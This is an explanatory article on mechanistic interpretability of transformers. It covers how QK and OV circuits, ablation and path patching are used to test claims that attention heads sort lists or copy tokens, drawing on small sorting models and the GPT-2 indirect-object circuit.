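# Testing claims that transformers sort and copy with attention heads, from small models to large ones

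## What an attention head computes and what a claim about it says

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights, but the same design works with a few thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal values to recover the procedure that produces its outputs. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the sequence to another.

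Sorting a list and copying an earlier symbol are among the simplest procedures that researchers claim to have found in attention heads. A small model that sorts is a good test case because the correct output is always known and the relevant weights fit into a few small tables. Results from a small model don't establish whether a large language model sorts or copies in the same way. For models of either size, a reader needs to know what a head computes and how much someone claims by saying that it "sorts".

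### From tokens to logits

A transformer works on symbols called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. In a sorting model, each number is a single token.

An embedding matrix, $W_E$, holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the row for the token at that position. Every attention head and MLP layer (a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time) adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves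 the probabilities unchanged.

Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one share from every component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls a component's share its direct logit attribution. This share leaves out indirect effects, such as when a head adds nothing useful to the logits itself but supplies what a later head depends on.

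### One head, two matrices

Each attention head has its own four weight matrices. At every position, $W_Q$ turns the residual stream into a query, $W_K$ turns it into a key and $W_V$ turns it into a value. In the models discussed here, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Its attention score for each of these is the dot product of its own query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the head's width. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream.

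*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) divides this computation into two parts that can be studied separately, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines how an attended token affects the output. The paper justifies this split with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

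Multiplying each part out, from the embedding at one end to the embedding or unembedding at the other, gives two square tables with a row and a column for every token:

- the QK circuit, $W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T$
- the OV circuit, $W_E W_V W_O W_U$

A row of the QK table belongs to one query token and lists the score that this token gives to every possible key token, before the division by the square root. A row of the OV table belongs to one attended token and lists how much each output logit would rise or fall if the head put all its attention on that token. Large positive numbers down the diagonal of the OV table therefore mean that attending to a token raises that token's own logit, which is what people usually mean by "this head copies". Elhage and colleagues found this hard to define exactly. They used the share of positive eigenvalues as a summary statistic, but warned that a matrix can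 have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit.

The formulas above follow *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), in which embeddings are row vectors. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so the attended token labels a column of their OV table. In both papers, query tokens label the rows of the QK table.

QK scores are comparable only within a row. The softmax weighs the possible keys for one query against each other, so a score of 6 in one row and 3 in another doesn't show which query attends more strongly. Both tables also leave out position and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream by an input-dependent factor before a head reads it. The omission is larger beyond the first layer, where the stream contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers as well as the token's own embedding.

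The split also restricts what one head can express. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and so raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV effect of "keep" is the same whichever word the head attends from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". They frequently saw such errors in one-layer models.

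### The sorting task

McDougall set the task in 2023 as a puzzle for interpretability researchers, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*. The model receives a list of distinct numbers, a separator token and then the same numbers in order:

[8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8]

From the separator onwards, the model has to predict the next token at each position. The correct output is 3 at SEP, 5 at the second 3, and 8 at the second 5. Outputs at the other positions don't count in training because they have no bearing on sorting. The unsorted numbers come in random order, SEP only marks their end, and nothing follows the final 8. When the trained model sorts a new list, it builds the ordered half from its own outputs.

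The first step is to find the smallest number in the list. Every later step is a successor query, which finds the smallest listed number larger than the current one. This holds only because the numbers are distinct. If the list contained two 5s, the correct output after the first 5 would be another 5.

Urdshals and Urdshals used lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, which together with a separator give a vocabulary of 52 tokens. Their standard model has one layer, two heads and no MLP. Each head's QK and OV circuits are 52-by-52 tables. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

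An example with invented numbers shows how the two tables could combine to answer one query. At the second 3, the head can attend to 8, 3, 5, SEP and the current 3; the remaining 5 and 8 come later in the sequence. Suppose that after scaling, the scores are 4 for the 5, 1 for the 8 and −5 for each of the other three tokens. The softmax then gives about 95% of the attention to 5 and just under 5% to 8. Suppose also that the OV rows for 5 and 8 each have a 10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The head then adds 9.5 to the logit for 5 and about 0.5 to the logit for 8. If nothing else contributes to the logits, the model outputs 5 with a probability above 99%. Some trained sorting models contain something close to this arrangement, while others contain quite different ones.

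The difficulty of a query depends partly on the gap, the difference between two neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. In the example, the gaps are 2 and 3. The ten-number lists of Urdshals and Urdshals have an average gap of about 4.7, compared with about 2.5 for lists of twenty numbers from the same range. Testing whether a model can sort longer lists therefore also tests it on smaller gaps.

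The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on whether it counts single queries or whole lists. If its errors were independent, a model that answers 99% of single queries correctly would sort only about 90% of ten-number lists without a mistake.

### How two heads copy a repeated pattern

In principle, one attention layer is enough to sort distinct numbers. Continuing a repeated pattern, such as following "blue fox ran blue" with "fox", is harder for a single layer, and the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found for it uses two heads in successive layers.

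1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "fox" it attends to "blue" and adds a transformed copy of "blue" to the residual stream. The stream at "fox" now encodes both the token itself and the token before it.
2. At the final "blue", an induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token.
3. The induction head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "fox" therefore encodes "blue", it matches the query, and "fox" gets a high attention score.
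4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the attended token, which raises the logit for "fox".

The shift in the keys is essential. Without the previous-token head, the key at "fox" would encode only "fox", and a query for "blue" would match the earlier "blue" instead of the token after it. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when one head's output enters another head's keys. To check this account, they gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The ordinary statistics of English could not help there, but the induction heads still attended to the predicted tokens. They also report such heads in much larger models.

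Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, measured how much the second layer adds. They generated sequences from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, but gave each sequence a few trigger characters. Each trigger had a successor that was drawn anew for each sequence and always followed it there, so a model could learn the successor only from an earlier occurrence in the same sequence. After the first occurrence, a two-layer transformer predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached around 55%.

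### Changing a component to see what it does

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the model depended on that output.

In patching, an investigator records an activation while the model runs on one input and inserts it into a run on another. They then check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

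In the sorting task, one could run the model on [8, 3, 6, SEP, 3], record a head's output at the last position, and insert it at the same position in a run on [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3]. If that head alone carries the answer, the model should output 6, which is not in the second list.

Ablation with a value from another input is the same operation as patching. Researchers use ablation to see whether the correct answer disappears, and patching to see whether a particular new answer replaces it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing a head's output with zeros can push a network into states it never reaches on real inputs, so an error may reflect the strange state more than the head's function. Later components may also compensate for the missing output (self-repair), in which case the ablation understates what the head was doing.

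### Four strengths of claim

"This head sorts the list" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model that contains the head sorts lists.
2. The head is active while the model sorts.
3. The model needs the head in order to sort.
4. The head, together with any other components named, carries out a stated algorithm on a stated range of lists.

The evidence that a model sorts is its accuracy on fresh inputs, and this supports the claim only for the lists tested. Qi and Zhong trained tiny sorting transformers at a bootcamp in 2023. One model made no mistakes in its first tests, but it failed on two of a further million lists that were generated to be hard. One of these was a list of nines with a single zero, for which the output included a 5. Random test lists are a weak check because they may rarely include the inputs that break a model.

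One can show that a head is active by plotting its attention weights or computing its direct logit attribution. Both methods observe the model without intervening on it, and both can mislead. Heads often attend heavily to a default token whose value vector is close to zero, which moves almost no information. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes models that output the correct next number even when a different token gets the most attention. In the induction mechanism, the previous-token head's attention pattern shows that the head attends one step back, but not that the copying depends on it.

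Ablation tests whether a model needs a head. If accuracy collapses without the head, the model needed it on those inputs, subject to the worries about zeros and self-repair. This result applies to the trained model tested, not necessarily to others with the same design. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them sorted perfectly at the training length. Removing the second attention layer left some at full accuracy and reduced others to roughly zero.

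A component that a model needs may still be only a small part of the procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a necessary circuit, whose removal degrades the behaviour, from a sufficient one, which still produces the behaviour when activations from an altered input replace all those outside the circuit. It reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Other components may therefore contribute substantially, especially on unusual inputs.

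The opposite mistake is to conclude from a successful patch that the patched components are necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a case in which researchers patch a set of components, see the output change and conclude that they have found "the" mechanism. The experiment shows that the set is sufficient to change the output, but other routes through the network might also be sufficient, and the model might not need this one. The paper recommends patching in both directions. Patching activations from an altered input into a normal run shows what breaks, and patching activations from the normal run into the altered one shows what they restore.

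The claim about an algorithm needs the most evidence, because very different procedures can produce the same sorted lists. It should include predictions that distinguish it from rival procedures: which number each head attends to for a given query, what the model will output after a particular patch, and on which lists it will fail. The QK and OV tables are a good source of such predictions, and patching is the natural way to test them. The range of inputs is also part of the claim. An experiment can refute "answers successor queries for ten distinct numbers between 0 and 50", but if the claim is only that the model "sorts", it is unclear whether a failure on twenty numbers counts against it.

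Researchers often move from one of these claims to a stronger one without saying so. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers commonly used ablation effects and faithfulness scores (measures of how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full model) in place of those assumptions. In a second audit, two human coders reviewed thirty papers and found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. If ablating a sorting head causes no loss of accuracy, the obvious assumption to test is that no other head has compensated for it.

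## Reading a sorting algorithm from the weights of a small model

A claim that a head carries out a particular algorithm starts as a guess about its two tables. When the numbers are distinct, the obvious guess is that a single head answers each successor query. Its QK circuit favours the smallest listed number larger than the current one, and its OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. Some trained models come close to this. Others sort by a different method, and at least one often attends to the wrong number but still gives the right answer.

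### What the two tables would have to contain

In this example, the list is [8, 3, 5] and the current token is 3, with SEP and the second 3 left out to keep the arithmetic short. If the scores for the keys 8, 3 and 5 are 0, 0 and 6, the softmax puts about 0.995 of the attention on 5.

These scores work for one query on one list. On the list [8, 3], the same row of the QK table would split the attention equally between 8 and 3, so the head would promote repeating 3 as strongly as moving on to 8. To work on every list, the row for 3 must score the key 4 highest, then 5, then 6 and so on, with 3 and all smaller numbers last. The row for every other number needs the same pattern relative to that number. On a grid with the numbers in increasing order along both sides, the QK table would have low values on and below the diagonal, and values above it that fall from left to right. The values in the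 row for SEP would have to fall from the smallest number to the largest, because the first answer is the smallest number in the list. In the OV table, the largest entry in each row would have to be on the diagonal.

Stated this way, the guess can be disproved by running the model on specific lists. For example, if the row for 3 has a higher score for 8 than for 5, the model should sort [8, 3, 5] incorrectly. With numbers from 0 to 50, there are 20,825 ways to choose a current number and two larger ones, and each is a separate test.

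The size of the steps between scores matters as well as their order. Urdshals and Urdshals consider the sorted sequence 10, 12, 15 with 10 as the current token. If the scores in row 10 fall in a straight line, the score for 12 exceeds the score for 15 by three times the slope, so close numbers are harder to separate than distant ones. The worst case is a run of consecutive numbers, where the correct number gets about $1 - e^{-d}$ of the attention if each step lowers the score by $d$. A share of 0.995 requires a $d$ of about 5.3, and the scores in row 0 would then have to fall by about 260 from the first larger number to the last.

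A head can find the successor even when its attention is diffuse. With $d = 1$, the correct number gets about 63% of the attention and the next one about 23%. If the OV diagonal is 20 everywhere and the other entries are zero, the correct number's logit still leads the next one's by 8, which gives odds of about 3,000 to 1.

Bagiński and Kolly gave an early report of the expected pattern in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, an entry for a January 2023 research sprint. They trained a one-layer attention-only transformer on lists of distinct numbers. On the project's page, they describe a model that searches the unsorted list for numbers greater than the current one and gives more weight to the closer ones. The pattern was clearest in models with one head, and adding heads led to more complex algorithms.

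Bagiński and Kolly also looked at models with no attention layer, which must guess the next number from the current one alone. The best accuracy these models can reach depends on the range of the numbers. When a list contains ten distinct numbers, the next number is exactly one more than the current one about 20% of the time if the range is 0 to 50, and about two-thirds of the time if it is 0 to 14. On the narrower range, a model could answer most successor queries without reading the list, so its accuracy on single queries is weak evidence of what its head does.

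### Three one-head models

Qi and Zhong used that narrow range for one of the three sorting models they trained at their bootcamp in 2023. Each model had one layer, one head and about 15,000 weights, with no MLP or normalisation. Position embeddings added information about each token's place in the sequence to its starting vector.

| Model | Lists | Where a position can attend | Whole lists sorted correctly |
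|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct numbers | Ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14 | Itself and earlier positions | 100% |
| Repeated numbers | Ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | Itself and earlier positions | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of hard lists |
| Two-way attention | One to ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | All positions | 100% at first, then two failures in a million hard lists |

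Qi and Zhong created the hard lists because an early version of the repeated-numbers model did badly on inputs such as five 0s and five 1s. Near the middle of the output, it often gave a 0 where a 1 belonged, or the reverse. They then switched to a generator that draws each list from a random subset of the digits, which makes repeats and close values common. They trained on these lists and planned to test each model on 4,000 of them and 4,000 ordinary random lists.

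The 100% score for distinct numbers covers all 3,003 ways to choose ten numbers from fifteen, but not every order of each set. The training data, about five million lists, probably included every sorted sequence. A perfect score on this task therefore can't rule out memorisation, so the evidence for an algorithm has to come from the weights.

The weights of the distinct-numbers model look much like the tables described above. Its QK table has high scores only above the diagonal, and smaller keys score higher, with some irregularities. The largest values in its OV table lie along the diagonal. Qi and Zhong also checked whether position disturbs the pattern and found that the key's position hardly mattered. Queries late in the output gave larger numbers slightly higher scores, as expected from the training data, but the difference was too small to change the order.

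Contrary to the simple account, the model attends more to the current number $q$ than to any number from $q + 6$ upwards. This is harmless for numbers from $q + 7$ upwards, because a list that omits only five of the fifteen numbers can't have a gap larger than 6. A gap of exactly 6 is possible, but only in nine of the 3,003 sets. One of these is 0 followed by 6 to 14. When the current token is 0, the head should attend to 6, but 0 has the higher score in the QK table. If the head simply copies the number it attends to most, the model should output a second 0.

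The model had its highest loss on a list with exactly these numbers, so the table did show where the model was weakest. The model still sorted the list, and Qi and Zhong suggest this was because it had seen all nine sets in training. The account "attend to the successor and copy it" holds for gaps of up to 5 but is incomplete for gaps of 6, because it leaves out whatever the weights do in this case.

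### Sorting by rank

The model with two-way attention can't use successor queries, because it never sees its own earlier answers. It receives the unsorted list and gives all its outputs at once, with the smallest number at the first position, the next at the second, and so on. To do this, it needs a way to find the number of a given rank directly. Qi and Zhong found one in its weights. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, the element at rank $k$, counting from zero, is

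$$\arg\max_x \left[\, \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x \,\right]$$

Here $x$ ranges over the possible outputs, and the bracketed expression acts as the logit for $x$. Each listed number contributes nothing until $x$ exceeds it, then subtracts one for every step beyond it. The last term adds $k + 0.5$ for every step. The total therefore rises while at most $k$ listed numbers lie below $x$ and falls once $k + 1$ do, so it peaks at the element of rank $k$. The extra 0.5 prevents ties, because without it the total would be flat between two neighbouring elements.

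For $a = [3, 10]$, the values at a few points are:

| $x$ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $\min(0, a_i - x)$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −7 | −11 |
| Total for $k = 0$ | 0 | **1.5** | 0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Total for $k = 1$ | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | **8** | 7 |

For $k = 0$, the total rises by 0.5 per step up to 3, then falls by 0.5 per step up to 10 and by 1.5 per step after that, so the answer is 3. For $k = 1$, it rises by 1.5 per step up to 3 and by 0.5 per step up to 10, then falls, so the answer is 10. Repeated numbers need no special treatment. With $a = [3, 3]$, the total peaks at 3 for both ranks.

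A single head can compute this formula. At most positions, the trained model attends almost evenly to the listed numbers from 0 to 8, which adds up one curve for each of them. Each curve is a row of the OV table. Plotted against the possible outputs, it consists of two nearly straight pieces that meet in a peak at the row's number, and the slopes are the same for all numbers. The term $(k + 0.5)x$ comes from BOS, a token that marks the beginning of the sequence. Attending to BOS raises the logits of larger outputs, and the attention on BOS relative to the listed numbers grows almost linearly with the output position.

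Attention weights have to add up to one, so the head adds the formula's total divided by a number that grows with the length of the list. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the same weights can sort lists of any length from one to ten. However, the correct answer's logit leads by a smaller margin on longer lists.

The weights depart from the formula in two ways. The number 9 gets less attention than the others, which doesn't matter because $\min(0, 9 - x)$ is zero for every digit. At the first output position, the head attends more to smaller numbers, so it seems to pick out the minimum there instead of adding up curves.

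The model failed on two of a million lists. On the list of seven 9s and a single 0, it put a 5 straight after the 0. On a list of eight 9s and two 8s, it output only one 8. Both errors occur next to the change from one value to the next, where the formula separates neighbouring candidates by only half a unit. For the second output of the first list, the total is $0.5x$, which reaches 4.5 at 9 and 2.5 at 5. The trained curves are only roughly straight, and seven copies of the same number multiply any bump in its curve by seven, which could be enough to create a false peak at 5. Qi and Zhong don't examine the errors in this detail, but they expect that more training lists with exactly two distinct values would probably remove them.

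The diagonal of the OV table can't distinguish this algorithm from the successor query. In both models, attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most, so both heads appear to copy if only the diagonal is checked. The models differ in the rest of the OV table and in the QK table, which is close to flat in one model and strongly ordered in the other.

### A model that seems to use both

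The repeated-numbers model did worst, even though its task looks the easiest. Its lists always had ten numbers, and it could read its own earlier outputs.

The plain successor query fails when numbers repeat. Gatmiry and colleagues note that a single attention layer without position information can't sort such lists because it can't track how many copies it has already output. Qi and Zhong describe a fix that uses position, in which the model should repeat the current number unless the list has at least as many larger numbers as there are places left to fill. For [3, 3, 7], two places are left after the first 3 and only one number is larger, so the model should repeat the 3. After the second 3, one place is left and one number is larger, so it should move on to 7.

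The repair requires an exact comparison of two counts, which is hard for a head that computes averages. Given a list with six 8s and four 9s, the model output seven 8s before moving on. Given another with five 1s and five 9s, it output an 8 between the two groups, although the list contains none.

Qi and Zhong think this model mixes the repaired successor query with the rank formula, though they aren't completely sure. For numbers from 0 to 4, its QK scores are nearly equal, as the rank formula requires. For numbers from 5 to 9, larger keys get more attention than smaller or equal ones, as the successor query requires. The OV curves have the same two straight pieces as in the two-way model. During training, the successor pattern appeared early across the QK table, and the first few rows later flattened out. Qi and Zhong suggest that the successor query is easier to start learning but harder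 to get right when numbers repeat, so the model learns it first and then can't fully replace it.

They tested this idea by giving a model of the same kind the same query vector for every current token, so that it could not use the number it had just output. Loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and accuracy rose to 100%. This is good evidence that access to the previous output leads training towards a worse solution. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because it shows only that one-directional attention can implement the rank formula. The claim that the original head runs one algorithm for small numbers and another for large ones still rests on the appearance of its QK table.

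### When the head attends to the wrong number

McDougall's sorted-list model, also from 2023, has two heads that mostly handle different ranges of numbers. McDougall's own solution to the puzzle begins with the successor query and adds one exception for large gaps and another for close numbers.

The model fails on large gaps, which are rare in its random training lists. With ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50, only about one gap in 290 is larger than 20. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the effect in a model of the same design. The parts of its QK tables next to the diagonal handled about 99% of the training queries, with a mean loss between 0.02 and 0.04. The parts far from the diagonal, which matter only for large gaps, each handled less than half a percent of the queries, with a mean loss between 0.30 and 0.62. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the correct number.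 In some of these parts the scores rose from left to right instead of falling, and under the successor account, such disorder should cause errors.

Close numbers have the opposite effect. When the list contains three close numbers $x < y < z$ and the current token is $x$, the head often attends more to $z$ than to $y$. According to the successor account, the model should then skip $y$, but it usually doesn't because of the entries beside the diagonal in the OV table. Attending to a number raises that number's logit the most, but also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

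Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that $y$ gets 0.4 of the attention and $z$ gets 0.6. Attending fully to $y$ would add 10 to the logit for $y$ and −2 to the logit for $z$. Attending fully to $z$ would add 10 to the logit for $z$ and 6 to the logit for $y$. The two logits are then

- for $y$: $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.6$
- for $z$: $0.4 \times (-2) + 0.6 \times 10 = 5.2$

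The model predicts $y$, with odds of about 11 to 1 over $z$. If the OV table had only its diagonal, the logits would be 4 for $y$ and 6 for $z$, and the model would predict $z$. Under pure copying, $y$ must receive more than half of the attention for the model to predict it, but with the off-diagonal entries in this example, a quarter is enough. These entries favor only the smaller candidate, which suits the task because the smaller candidate is always the correct answer.

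Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a one-head version, where such entries appeared as stripes beside the OV diagonal late in training, after both tables had taken the expected shape. The stripes may serve the same function as the entries in the two-head model. Someone who analyzed the one-head model before the stripes appeared would have described a head that only copies.

Someone who looked only at the attention map would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both McDougall's model and the two-way model. For close numbers in McDougall's model, the most-attended number is $z$, and taking it as the model's output would have meant recording errors that the model didn't make. In the two-way model, the map is almost flat at most positions, so a reader looking for a successor query would have concluded that the head plays no part in sorting, although it is the model's only head.

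Predicting the model's output from its weights therefore requires both tables. The predicted logits are the sum of each attended token's OV row, multiplied by its attention weight, and the direct contribution of the current token's embedding. The predicted token is the one with the largest logit. If the sum also includes biases and position embeddings, it should match the logits of Qi and Zhong's models exactly, because those models have no normalisation. McDougall's model uses layer normalisation, so the match is only approximate unless the calculation also applies the scaling factor recorded for each input.

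## Testing the account by changing activations

Predicting the logits from the two tables works for a one-layer model but soon becomes unmanageable with more layers, because the inputs to later heads include the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. Researchers therefore test an account by changing activations while the model runs. Ablation tests only whether a component matters. Patching tests what information it carries, and causal scrubbing tests a claim about all of its inputs.

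### Removing a head's output

Every ablation tests the prediction that performance falls if the model needs the head. The head's activations can be replaced with zeros, an average over reference inputs (mean ablation) or a value from one other input (resample ablation), and each replacement removes different information.

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, including whatever the head adds on every input. Suppose a head in a sorting model always lowers the logit of SEP. Without it, the model might output SEP instead of a number, and accuracy would drop sharply even if another head did all the sorting. The result would be a false positive for the claim that the ablated head sorts.

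Mean ablation keeps what is constant across the reference inputs and removes what varies. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred it because later components may rely on a head's average output, and because replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results. But keeping the constant part can also produce false negatives. In Qi and Zhong's two-way sorting model, the term $(k + 0.5)x$ depends on the output position, not on the numbers in the list. If an investigator averages the head's output separately at each position, over lists of one length, the average still contains this term. The ablated model would probably still output small numbers early and large ones late, so the investigator would underestimate what the head does.

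Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one it produces on another input, but that output can also promote an answer. Suppose two heads jointly promote 5 on [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3], and we replace one head's output with its output on [8, 3, 6, SEP, 3]. That head now promotes 6, so the model may get the answer wrong even if the other head alone would have been enough. The opposite error occurs if the replacement comes from [9, 3, 5, SEP, 3]. The answer there is still 5, so the replacement changes little and the head looks unnecessary even if it is needed.

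Any of these ablations can miss a head that has a duplicate. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one alone has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. A head's importance then depends on which other heads are present. Self-repair makes this problem worse, because some heads take over only after the ablation.

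### Following one path through GPT-2 small

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component. If the prediction changes, the head may have acted on the logits directly or through any later head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the changed value only along chosen routes.

They used it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

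To measure how a head affects a target, such as the logits or the queries of a later head, path patching goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered version with three unrelated names, and record the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but compute the target's input as if the head had produced its output from the altered sentence. The change can travel through the residual stream and the MLP layers, while other heads on the way keep their original outputs.
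3. Recompute everything after the target as usual and measure the change in the logit difference.

When the target was the logits, changing three heads in the last layers caused a large drop, so these heads normally promote the correct name. Changing two others caused a large rise. Wang and colleagues then targeted the queries of the three helpful heads and continued backwards through the model in this way until they had a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

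| Class | Acts at | Mainly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Write "John" into the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Give the same signal by another route |
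| S-inhibition heads | The last token | The second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last token | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | The last token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | The last token | Varies from head to head | Replace the name movers after an ablation |

The induction heads have the attention pattern that Elhage and colleagues described, but this circuit uses their output mainly to point to a position. An investigator who looked only at the attention pattern would have misidentified their role in the circuit.

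In a separate test, Wang and colleagues checked whether the name movers copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Path patching counts a route through MLP layers as direct, so it can attribute to a head what an MLP layer does with the head's output. This is a concern in GPT-2 small, because ablating all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The method can also miss heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and a new search found the backup name movers, which the first search had missed.

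### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether their 26 heads were a good account of the whole model. They wrote $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when a circuit $C$ runs with everything outside it mean-ablated, and $F(M)$ for the full model. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. They then set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
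- **Completeness:** for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be a subset $K$ without $v$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness test detects missing duplicates. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that whole mechanism, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty while the model still works, which shows that the circuit was incomplete. The minimality test must also allow a choice of $K$, because a duplicated head may matter only after its duplicate is removed.

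The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Each component changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$, which is a low threshold. The circuit did worst on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search, which built up $K$ one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

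A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough without the other criteria. It left out the backup and negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was the better circuit. But it did much worse when Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads, because the full model had backups and the simpler circuit didn't. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

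If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, as the account claims, it should also make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so length alone wasn't the cause. The result is better evidence for duplicate detection than for the role of the particular heads, since any mechanism that relies on repetition would fail in the same way.

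### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% is a property of the measurement as well as of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, one connection between two components (an edge) or a full path from input to output
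- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges at the specified token positions, which matches the account more closely, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while using more sentences to compute the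 mean raised it.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 4/4.5, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. On individual prompts the score sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The average can therefore look good even if the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

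Scores also depend on the form of the prompt. Miller and colleagues found higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's edges. The form of the test sentences made more difference than the form of the sentences used to find the circuit. On sentences with the repeated name first, a circuit found on that form scored 0.12 and a circuit found on the other form scored 0.20. On sentences with the repeated name second, the same two circuits scored −0.25 and −0.12, respectively.

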